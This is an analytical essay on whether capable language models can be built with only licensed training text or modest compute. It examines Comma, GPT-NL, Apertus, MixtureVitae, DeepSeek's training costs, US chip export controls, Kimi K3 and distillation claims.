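The openly licensed model from 2025, Comma, was trained on a collection of text called the Common Pile. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues gathered about 8 terabytes of text for the collection from 30 sources (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). They accepted public-domain text and text under licenses that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, and left out works whose licenses forbid commercial use or adaptation.

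The sources include research papers, Stack Exchange, US government documents, patents going back to 1782, 40 million pages of American court decisions, books published before 1929, Wikipedia and a large amount of code. The team chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that release their own videos under an open license, and transcribed over 470,000 hours of speech from them. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of the web for license markers, then checked the thousand largest sites by hand because an open license on a page may apply only to one picture.

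Kandpal and colleagues worried most about "license laundering", which happens when someone reposts a copyrighted work under a license they had no right to give. They rejected several existing collections because they couldn't trust their license labels. They admit that some unlicensed text has probably slipped through, such as passages from copyrighted books quoted in government reports. The team therefore can't show that unlicensed text was absent, but it would be surprising if a few stray passages explained how well the model performs.

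The team also avoided text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce text that others may freely license.

Kandpal and colleagues compared the Common Pile with other collections by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection, and giving them the same tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on a cleaned and rebalanced version of the Common Pile beat the models trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test. One of those three, KL3M, consists almost entirely of government documents. It comes closest to a test of training without copyrighted material, though not very close, because government documents are only one kind of public-domain text.

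Models trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages that includes unlicensed text, scored best on most of the tests. Models trained on the Common Pile did better on the two tests that resemble school and university exams, probably because it contains many research papers and textbooks. They did clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense, such as HellaSwag, in which a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a scene. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that traces HellaSwag scores to text about hobbies and sports, tutorials and personal blogs. The Common Pile has little of this text, partly because people who write about their hobbies seldom attach an open license.

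The two Comma models are larger, with 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the team compared it with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, including the first version of Meta's Llama. Comma beat them on more than half of the tests. It was well ahead on programming and strong on exam questions, but it lagged on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects. The second Comma model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and performed about as well as Llama 2 and two other models trained on the same number of tokens.

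Kandpal and colleagues also included Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, to show what current practice could achieve. It did better than Comma on most of the tests, but it has slightly more parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Comma run and 36 times as many as the smaller one. The comparison can't show how much of Qwen's lead comes from the kind of text and how much from the amount.

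### Which claims Comma refutes

Comma refutes the broad claim about useful models only if a model about as good as Llama 2 counts as useful. Many people were using Llama 2 when OpenAI wrote to the Lords, so this seems like a fair standard.

It probably also refutes the claim that in December 2023 nobody could have trained such a model without unlicensed text. The team gathered its text in late 2024 and cleaned it with some newer tools, but most of the text already existed in 2023, and the team copied the model's design from Llama. A team that started in 2023 might have trained a slightly worse model.

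The claim about leading models holds even by 2023 standards, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, which was far better than Llama 2, nine months before it gave evidence to the House of Lords.

The limited supply of text is also a reason to think that matching the leaders would be hard. The team training the first Comma model aimed to repeat no source more than six times. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team went through the same mixture about twice, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources. Earlier research suggests that a model gains less and less from so much repetition. Using the same mixture for 36 trillion tokens, the number used to train Qwen3, would require repeating some sources more than 200 times.

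A similar difference in scale stopped small classes from working as well across California as they had in Tennessee. A developer could get more text by paying for it, persuading more owners to license their work openly, or generating it with models. But none of these methods is an existence proof until somebody uses it at that scale.

Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a typical collection of training text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. Whether that makes unlicensed text necessary "at acceptable cost" depends on who has to accept the cost, since writers bear it as unpaid work if developers don't pay them.

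### A Dutch model with only authorized text

Openly licensed text is much scarcer in most other languages. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) reports that Common Corpus, an open collection of about 2 trillion tokens, has around 8 billion in Dutch, and that most of the Dutch text is about 140 years old.

GPT-NL is a Dutch language model that the research organization TNO is building with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs computing facilities for Dutch universities. The project trains only on text it has permission to use, including public-domain and openly licensed text, text from public bodies, and material that owners have licensed to GPT-NL directly. The most valuable addition was an archive from nearly all the major Dutch newspapers.

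GPT-NL is stricter than the Common Pile about Wikipedia, whose license requires people who adapt its text to share the result on the same terms. Van Oort and colleagues left Wikipedia out because they think a court might regard a language model as an adaptation of its training text, in which case they might have to release the model under Wikipedia's license. The project is less strict about video transcripts, since it uses YouTube Commons, a collection that Kandpal and colleagues rejected because they couldn't rely on its licenses.

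The project trained its model between June and December 2025. *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has 26 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, counting repeats. By the second pass, the collection contained about 549 billion tokens, of which 42% were code and only 11% were Dutch. The project had even less Dutch text during the first pass, so it repeated that text six or seven times.

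The first results were poor. On a test of factual knowledge in Dutch, GPT-NL scored 2 on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect score is 100. It got 19 for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and 51 for reading comprehension. Its 61 for summarizing is roughly what a model that can't summarize Dutch well would get, because scores on that test cluster near the top of the scale.

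Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) reports that Edwin Rijgersberg, a former GPT-NL project leader at the forensic institute, compared these scores with those of three other models. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on every test, although none of their developers had focused specifically on Dutch.

Open Future, a European think tank, then compared GPT-NL with Apertus, a model that a group of Swiss public institutions released in September 2025. Both projects are publicly funded and try to respect copyright, but they differ on what that requires. European Union law lets developers mine text that they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The Apertus team used the open web on that basis and removed pages whose owners objected, even if they did so after the pages had been collected. GPT-NL uses a text only if its owner has given permission.

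The smaller version of Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-NL on all four tests. It scored about 41 on factual knowledge, close to the score of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022.

### Why GPT-NL's scores don't prove necessity

Open Future acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment and that something other than the choice of text might explain the gap. It still concludes that GPT-NL's refusal to use the open web holds the model back. That may be true, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports.

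The Apertus team had more text as well as different text. GPT-NL might have done much better with several times as much authorized text, or it might have done badly with the same small amount of web text. GPT-NL also had a modest budget of €13.5 million and trained on 88 Nvidia H100 chips. Open Future took GPT-NL's scores from a version that had not yet been fine-tuned, and fine-tuning might raise them a little. The Apertus model in the comparison had not been fine-tuned either, so the lack of fine-tuning matters more for judging the final product than for explaining the gap.

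The format of the tests may also have lowered GPT-NL's scores. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues point out that it did badly on tests that required a single-letter answer. A model may do badly on such tests even if it can give the correct answer in another form.

GPT-NL also scored only 10 on an English-language test of knowledge about life in the United Kingdom. Its makers had over 200 billion tokens of English, so a shortage of Dutch text can't fully explain its trouble with facts.

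Comma makes it harder still to blame the licenses alone. It was also trained only on authorized text, yet it did especially well on MMLU, a set of exam questions. GPT-NL's worst result among the four was on the Dutch version of the same test. Comma's training data was in English and included Wikipedia. GPT-NL's developers had little Dutch text to work with and excluded Wikipedia, even though its license lets anyone copy it. GPT-NL therefore went without some licensed text too, which is not what the dispute about unlicensed text concerns.

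To find out how much the permission rule reduced GPT-NL's performance, TNO would have to train a second model with the same design and budget and add the web text that European law allows. If the second model did well, the rule would be the likely cause of the first one's weakness. Even then, another team might do well without web text by using a method TNO had missed.

GPT-NL's scores are still evidence about what most developers can manage, though they don't refute the counterexample in English. The project had public money, competent engineers and the cooperation of the country's newspapers, but its model scored well below a smaller one whose makers had been less strict. Anyone building a model for an even smaller language under the same rules should expect difficulty.

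Van Oort and colleagues want GPT-NL to explain information that it receives from a reliable database, not to be a store of facts, so a low score for factual knowledge is less of a failure by their own standard. The summarizing score is more of a problem because summarizing is one of the three tasks they designed the model for.

Outsiders can't yet check any of this. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that five organizations began trying a test version in late February 2026. The Dutch national library, KB, a project partner, expected a public version at the end of the year. In late November, TNO's *GPT-NL* page still announced no public release. TNO promised there to make the trained parameters available under a controlled license, so that the project knows who is using them.

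According to Open Future, the newspapers received no advance payment for their archives and will share half of GPT-NL's net license revenue. If few people pay for the model, the newspapers will have supplied the text almost for free. Anyone who cites the project to show that licensing is affordable should count the newspapers' contribution as part of the cost.

### What Apertus is an example of

Apertus is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can train a usable model if owners are allowed to opt out. It does not refute the claim that developers need unlicensed text, because its makers used a great deal of it, lawfully, under the European exception.

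That bears on OpenAI's 2025 statement to the British government that an opt-out system would not be workable for developers, and that only the richest technology companies would be able to get enough data. The Apertus team consisted of two universities and a supercomputing center, which were hardly poor but were not technology companies with large stores of data.

OpenAI has two reasonable replies. First, Apertus was not a leading model, so it doesn't show how much opt-outs would hinder a company that wants to build one. Second, most owners hadn't opted out when Apertus's makers collected their web data. If Britain made opting out easy and most owners did so, the next team would have much less data to train on. The approach might work only while most owners don't opt out, just as leaving early avoids traffic only while most commuters don't do it.

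Developers also can't easily be sure that they have respected every opt-out. Van Oort and colleagues say that owners can opt out in many machine-readable ways and that no available tool finds them all with an acceptable error rate. GPT-NL's makers therefore left out text whose status was unclear. OpenAI complained to the government about the same lack of standards and asked for a law under which the status wouldn't matter.

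### Text that other models wrote

A developer can avoid training on unlicensed text and still benefit from it by using a model that someone else trained on it. This is the most common hidden input in claims about clean data, and readers can easily miss it because the developer may describe it openly.

Even Comma's training data includes a little text produced by a model trained on web audio. Kandpal and colleagues transcribed their YouTube videos with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program. But Whisper only transcribed speech from openly licensed videos, so it probably added very little knowledge from its own training data.

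Some of GPT-NL's Dutch training text was produced by other models. To replace Wikipedia, van Oort and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a free database, and wrote a program that turned each one into a Dutch sentence. The results were stiff and repetitive, so they had Microsoft's Phi-4 model rewrite them. They also used a machine-translation model to put English and Spanish video transcripts into Dutch. They allow this text because its facts come from lawful sources, and they exclude text that a model makes up from scratch. That rule is sensible if the concern is where the facts come from, but a language model also has to learn how people write, and GPT-NL learned this partly from other models. TNO says that training from scratch keeps GPT-NL from inheriting copyright risks from existing models. That claim seems too strong for the parts of the collection that other models rewrote or translated.

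In MixtureVitae, a collection of 211 billion tokens, text from other models matters much more. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on it and compared them with identical models trained on other collections. With 300 billion tokens of training, the largest model easily beat those trained on other permissively licensed text on average, and came close to some of the best collections of ordinary web text. Its greatest strength was in arithmetic and programming. These are some of the scores, in percent:

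| Training text | Licensing | Grade-school math problems | Short programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | Mostly permissive | 53 | 38 |
| The text used for Comma | Open | 6 | 22 |
| Common Corpus | Open | 2 | 5 |
| DCLM | Ordinary web text | 2 | 1 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | Ordinary web text | 3 | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that capable models don't depend on indiscriminate scraping of copyrighted text. They also ran an experiment showing that the strength in math comes mainly from worked problems and instructions. In a shorter run, the model scored 47% on math when trained on the full collection, 41% without the web pages, and 3% without the worked problems and instructions.

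Language models wrote much of that material. Nguyen and colleagues required permissive licenses for both the models and the examples they started from. But a model's license covers only how people may use the model, so a permissively licensed model may have been trained on unlicensed text. For example, Microsoft trained Phi-3 partly on filtered web pages and released it under a permissive license, and MixtureVitae includes instructions that came from Phi-3. Readers who see only the word "permissive" could therefore miss the unlicensed text, just as readers of OpenAI's evidence could miss that "copyrighted" text includes licensed text.

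Some of MixtureVitae's other text also has no explicit license. Nguyen and colleagues include government websites on the argument that copying them is fair use, and they describe the collection as reducing legal risk rather than removing it. MixtureVitae is therefore not a counterexample to the claim about unlicensed text.

The table also gives reason to doubt a new necessity claim, Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that permissively licensed human writing is not enough by itself to teach a model advanced reasoning. Models trained on ordinary web text did just as badly at math, so the licenses can't be the reason. Those collections lacked a large supply of worked problems. The questions in MixtureVitae include the practice set for the math test, which gave its model an advantage over the others. Nguyen and colleagues checked that the test questions themselves had not leaked into the training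 text, and the scores held up.

Whether text from other models should count against a project depends on the rule under debate. Suppose Parliament forbade developers to train on unlicensed text from next year but let them keep using existing models. MixtureVitae would then be good evidence that small models could still learn math, because the models that wrote its problems would still be available. MixtureVitae would be no evidence either way if the rule also covered text written by such models, or if the question were whether the industry could have developed without unlicensed text. To get evidence on those questions, someone could have a model like Comma write the problems and then train another model on them.

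### Permitted text in fine-tuning only

Some of the smallest figures for training data come from work on fine-tuning. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues presented s1, a model that outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on competition math after fine-tuning on 1,000 worked problems. People who don't know that this figure covers only fine-tuning may take it as proof that a strong model needs hardly any data.

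Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 1,000 problems with worked solutions written by a Google model. They started with a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which had already learned from about 18 trillion tokens, including a great deal of web text. The 1,000 problems taught it to reason at greater length about things it mostly knew already. As an existence proof, s1 refutes the claim that teaching a pretrained model to do this takes an enormous set of examples. It is not evidence about how much text the pretraining took, or whether anyone had permission to use that text.

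The same problem arises when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model on documents that it owns or has licensed, and then presents the result as a model built on permitted data. Fine-tuning text is a tiny part of a model's training text. Slides from GPT-NL (2026) list about 170 million tokens of fine-tuning text and about 540 billion tokens of pretraining text for that project, so the fine-tuning text is roughly 0.03% of the total. GPT-NL's makers sought permission for both. If a company had permission only for the fine-tuning text, its model would be no evidence that anyone can do without the rest.

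## Compute: whether strong models need vast numbers of chips

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model from the month before that it said had cost less than $6 million to train. A week later, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the panic in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025).

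People said that DeepSeek had refuted three claims: that a strong model needs a huge final training run, that a developer needs a lot of compute in total, and that US limits on chip exports slow China down. The cost of V3's final run bears directly only on the first. To judge the claim about total compute, we also need to know what other compute DeepSeek had, and for the claim about exports, we need some idea of what Chinese companies would have built without the limits.

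### What the $5.576 million covers

Developers train models on chips called GPUs, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek adds up the GPU-hours for V3 and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
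| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, so pretraining took about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

Some commentators dismissed DeepSeek's results as propaganda, but 2.788 million GPU-hours is about what such a run should take. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, in this case 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

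6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A separate calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Anyone can download V3 and confirm the number of parameters, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens.

DeepSeek reports that V3 performed about as well as leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that V3 came close on some important tasks but said that Sonnet was still much better at real-world programming. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did no better even though Meta used better chips and 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek.

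V3 therefore refutes the claim that a model about as good as the leaders of mid-2024 needs a final run costing $50 million or $100 million. Many people had reason to believe that claim, since Sam Altman said in 2023 that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* (2025). V3 does not refute the claim that the best model at a given date needs a run that expensive. Its final run was also not small by ordinary standards, since it took nearly 80 times as many operations as training a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

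The much lower figure in the CTV headline comes from the version of the R1 paper that appeared in Nature in September 2025. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek reports using 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Making some of the training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour.

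That sum covers only turning V3's pretrained base into a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) notes that it is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base. The two figures add up to $5.87 million, which excludes DeepSeek's earlier tests on a smaller model, run on a different type of chip. DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 partly on reasoning from an R1-series model, and the figure for V3 does not include the cost of training that model.

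### What else DeepSeek had

According to DeepSeek's report on V3, the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which developers remove or change one part of a design to see whether it matters. In his 2025 testimony to Congress, *DeepSeek*, Gregory Allen put the number of earlier experiments in the hundreds. He also said that the figure left out fine-tuning, but it includes $10,000 for that.

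DeepSeek could afford to experiment because of its parent company, High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using AI. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the best then on sale, and only four other companies in China had as many. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek later had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. It compared presenting $6 million as the cost of V3 to presenting one line of a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

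The server estimate is 292 times the cost of the final run, but it isn't the true cost of V3 either, because servers last for years and High-Flyer and DeepSeek also used theirs for trading, other research and answering users' questions. Comparing GPU-hours is fairer. If 50,000 chips ran all year, they would provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's final run would take up 0.6% of them. If DeepSeek used ten times as many GPU-hours on experiments as on the final run, the whole project would have taken about 31 million GPU-hours (7% of the year's supply), worth $61 million. The estimate of $1.63 billion sets only a loose upper limit on what DeepSeek spent on V3.

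The estimate also relies partly on anonymous sources. Patel and colleagues were more confident that DeepSeek had spent over $500 million on hardware, which would still mean it had a great deal of compute. Amodei guessed that the reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. Since DeepSeek had large total compute, it is not a counterexample to the claim that developers need it. Allen is right to reject the conclusion that developers don't need large numbers of chips.

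But owning many chips doesn't prove that DeepSeek needed them all. To find out, someone would have to try with far fewer. Later companies are the best candidates because DeepSeek published many of its methods, so they can skip some of the experiments that led to them. On paper, the engineers with $10 million whom Altman called hopeless could now pay for V3's final run and have $4.4 million left for salaries, data and mistakes. Their model would match the leading models of 2024.

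In their January 2025 analysis, Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because the figure would reveal how many chips it owned. The figure published in September was about 5% of V3's. Amodei's guess that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap" was closer, although the published figure again leaves out the early experiments.

### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

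Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure for the final run but denied that it was remarkable. His argument starts with how fast training gets cheaper. In 2020 his team at OpenAI estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the yearly factor was about 4, counting better hardware and engineering too.

Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote. At a factor of 4 a year, a model just as good should have cost between a third and a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei also thought that V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, by an amount that a company could make up by spending about twice as much on training. So V3 should have cost less for two reasons, and the savings multiply:

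4 × 2 = 8.

Amodei said that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $40 million, the trend predicts $5 million for a model like V3, slightly less than DeepSeek reported. He concluded that V3 was on trend at best, and that the only new thing was that the first company to reach the expected cost was Chinese.

Amodei heads a competitor of DeepSeek's. In the same essay he argues for export controls that would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up with his own. The fourfold rate, the twofold gap in quality and Sonnet's approximate cost all come from him, and he declined to give Sonnet's exact cost. This is a reason to see how far the conclusion depends on his numbers:

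| Yearly fall in cost | V3's shortfall in quality | Expected saving after a year | V3 is on trend if the American model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold | $45 million |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 6-fold | $33 million |
| 4-fold | None | 4-fold | $22 million |
| 1.68-fold | 2-fold | 3.4-fold | $19 million |

The threefold rate, which CSIS cites, is an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI and covers algorithms alone. Most of these costs fit "a few" tens of millions, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. The choice of American model to compare with V3 matters much more. V3 looks normal next to Anthropic's model, but its saving is far larger than expected next to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released that model in July 2024, five months before V3. A fourfold yearly fall would give a saving of about 1.8-fold over five months, but DeepSeek's saving in GPU-hours was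 11-fold.

This is probably partly because Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which takes a lot of compute. Allen adds that American companies already understood some of DeepSeek's improvements but had not disclosed them. People who could see only published models therefore had good reason to be more surprised than Amodei was.

Even if Amodei is right, V3 still refutes the claim that a model of its quality needs an enormous final training run, because a counterexample does not have to be surprising. His argument does undermine the further conclusion that AI companies will need fewer chips from now on. He expects them to put every saving into training a better model for the same money or more, because a better model is worth so much to them.

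### Whether the export controls had failed

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia got around them with the H800, which computes as fast as the H100, its best chip at the time, but exchanges data more slowly, so Nvidia could legally sell it to Chinese companies. US officials had expected a new chip for China to take years. Former officials told Allen that they had recognized the problem by December 2022, but the government did not ban the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the year between the two sets of rules exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

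DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, and the model's design supports this. Many of its techniques reduce the amount of data that chips have to exchange, which is where the H800 is weak. V3 is therefore not an example of a model trained without advanced American chips. Allen grants "some merit" to the view that the export controls had failed, but by this he means that the first version let these chips through.

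Brookings, another Washington think tank, argued more generally in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that scarcity fosters innovation, because engineers who can't get more chips learn to use the ones they have more efficiently. On this view, the controls may have sped up China's progress. Brookings also mentioned two older weaknesses in the controls: a black market in chips and the ease of renting computing power abroad.

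The next day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called DeepSeek "a single data point in a much larger competition". The foundation, which favors the controls, argued that they limit the total compute available to China and were never meant to stop every project. It conceded that scarcity had pushed DeepSeek to seek efficient methods, but doubted that anyone would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their chips for the same benefit. It also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

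Liang had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but he was in a better position than anyone in Washington to know what was holding DeepSeek back. His remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped the company.

V3 can't settle whether the controls slow China, because Chinese companies might have built a stronger model, or built V3 sooner, without them. Answering that question requires other evidence. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

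V3 does refute the claim that the controls would keep Chinese companies from building near-frontier models at all. Supporters of the controls now tend to deny having meant that. Amodei wrote that he didn't believe the controls were ever designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, only the millions that he thought the most powerful future models would need. This narrows the claim after a counterexample, but the narrower claim can be tested. If he and the foundation were right, Chinese companies should have found it harder to keep up as American companies moved to newer and larger sets of chips.

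### Kimi K3

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Liu (2026) reported in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that it performed close to the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some people in Silicon Valley feared the Chinese were only weeks behind. They probably underestimated the American lead, which Dan Wang put at six to nine months that November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026).

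Amodei had judged V3 to be about level with American models seven to ten months older. On these estimates, the delay hardly changed in nearly two years, which is some evidence against the prediction that the controls would have more effect over time. It isn't strong evidence, because the same delay means a larger difference in ability if models now improve more in eight months than they did in 2024.

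K3 adds little to the claim about final training runs. It has about four times as many parameters as V3, and its success would be relevant to that claim only if Moonshot had trained it with unusually little compute. K3 matters mainly for the claim about exports, because a second Chinese company came close to the frontier nearly three years after the ban on the H800.

After the launch, Moonshot reportedly ran short of computing capacity. A shortage at that point would affect inference, which means running the finished model for users. Training is one large job, but inference uses computing capacity every time someone asks a question, so a popular model can need more chips after its release than before it. A company with too few chips might therefore build an excellent model and still be unable to sell it to everyone who wants it. Whether K3 counts as a success without vast numbers of chips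 depends on whether success means building a strong model or running a service that millions of people can use.

The difference between training and inference also matters for claims about Chinese chips. In April 2026, TechInsights (2026) described DeepSeek's V4 as performing at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 while "running on domestic Huawei chips". This doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 without Nvidia chips, since the Huawei support described in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* (2026) is for inference. To refute the claim that China needs foreign chips to train leading models, someone would have to show that a leading model was trained entirely on Chinese chips.

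Even then, one model would not show that Huawei could supply China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, including two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still finds that those chips would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

### Learning from a rival's answers

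A developer can also save compute by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling their models on a large scale, and that the White House made a similar accusation in April 2026.

In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also claimed that distillation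 had let DeepSeek understate the cost of V3. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

In its exchanges with Nature's referees and in the supplement to the R1 paper, DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work showed that the method was probably good enough without them.

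A few billion tokens would be a tiny share of the 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining, but they could still have mattered a lot, since s1 gained a great deal from 1,000 worked problems.

If the agencies are right, distillation is a hidden input, and it affects the three claims differently. The final run still took 2.788 million GPU-hours, regardless of where the training text came from. The claim about total compute becomes harder to refute, because a model that learned from GPT-4 benefited from OpenAI's chips as well as DeepSeek's. Distillation would also be a way around the controls, since a company can copy an American model's answers without importing anything. But it helps a company keep up more than get ahead, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

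Other analysts put more weight on efficiency. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had found ways to reduce the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others, by about a factor of ten. He thought they did so because they had less compute. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, likewise traced the Chinese industry's interest in efficiency partly to its limited access to compute and capital. Some customers pay less as a result. An executive at a company that measures how businesses use AI told Osmonbekov that recent Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the price of American ones.

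Distillation and efficiency account for different things, although people often present them as rival explanations. V3's design shows why training on each token took so little compute, and CSIS notes that Western researchers have confirmed that DeepSeek's techniques work. Distillation, if it happened, would help explain why the model learned so much from those tokens. A laboratory could measure distillation's contribution by training one model with a rival's outputs and an otherwise identical one without them.

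### The compute gap

Estimates of how much compute the United States has range from five to ten times China's total. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 15% of the world's compute and all other countries besides the United States have about 10%, which leaves the United States with about five times as much as China. Wang estimates roughly seven times as much, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates ten.

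Amodei's trend makes it possible to work out roughly how far behind such a gap should put a country. If the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, someone with 1/n of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model after

log n / log 4 years.

That comes to about 14 months for a fivefold gap, 17 months for a sevenfold gap and 20 months for a tenfold gap. Wang estimates the actual delay at only six to nine months.

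So Chinese companies seem to be doing better than their share of the world's chips would predict. Distillation could explain some of the difference, and so could better engineering or the ideas that American researchers publish. National totals may also be the wrong comparison, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and no single company trains a model on the whole country's supply. The calculation is too rough to show which of these explanations is right, but it is evidence against any simple rule that a country's models can only be as good as its share of the chips.

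Chinese companies have also been able to use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centers without importing any. Brookings described this loophole in January 2025, and the Foundation for American Innovation wanted to close it. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Moonshot relied on such data centers for K3, then K3, like V3, shows what a Chinese company can do with American chips that the controls did not yet cover.

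Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). As one of the companies affected, Moonshot may have reasons to exaggerate the harm, but its prediction was reported before the outcome and is specific enough to be proved wrong. If Moonshot loses access and still releases a major new model on its usual schedule, the case for the controls will be weaker. If the release takes a year or more, the delay will be better evidence that chip limits slow China than anything V3 or K3 could provide, though other problems can also delay a model.

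### Whether K3 makes DeepSeek more than an exception

V3 had already disproved the claim that the controls would keep every Chinese company away from the frontier, so K3 was not needed to refute it. A second success matters for claims about what usually happens, such as the claim that DeepSeek was a lucky exception with unusually good engineers and a rich parent company.

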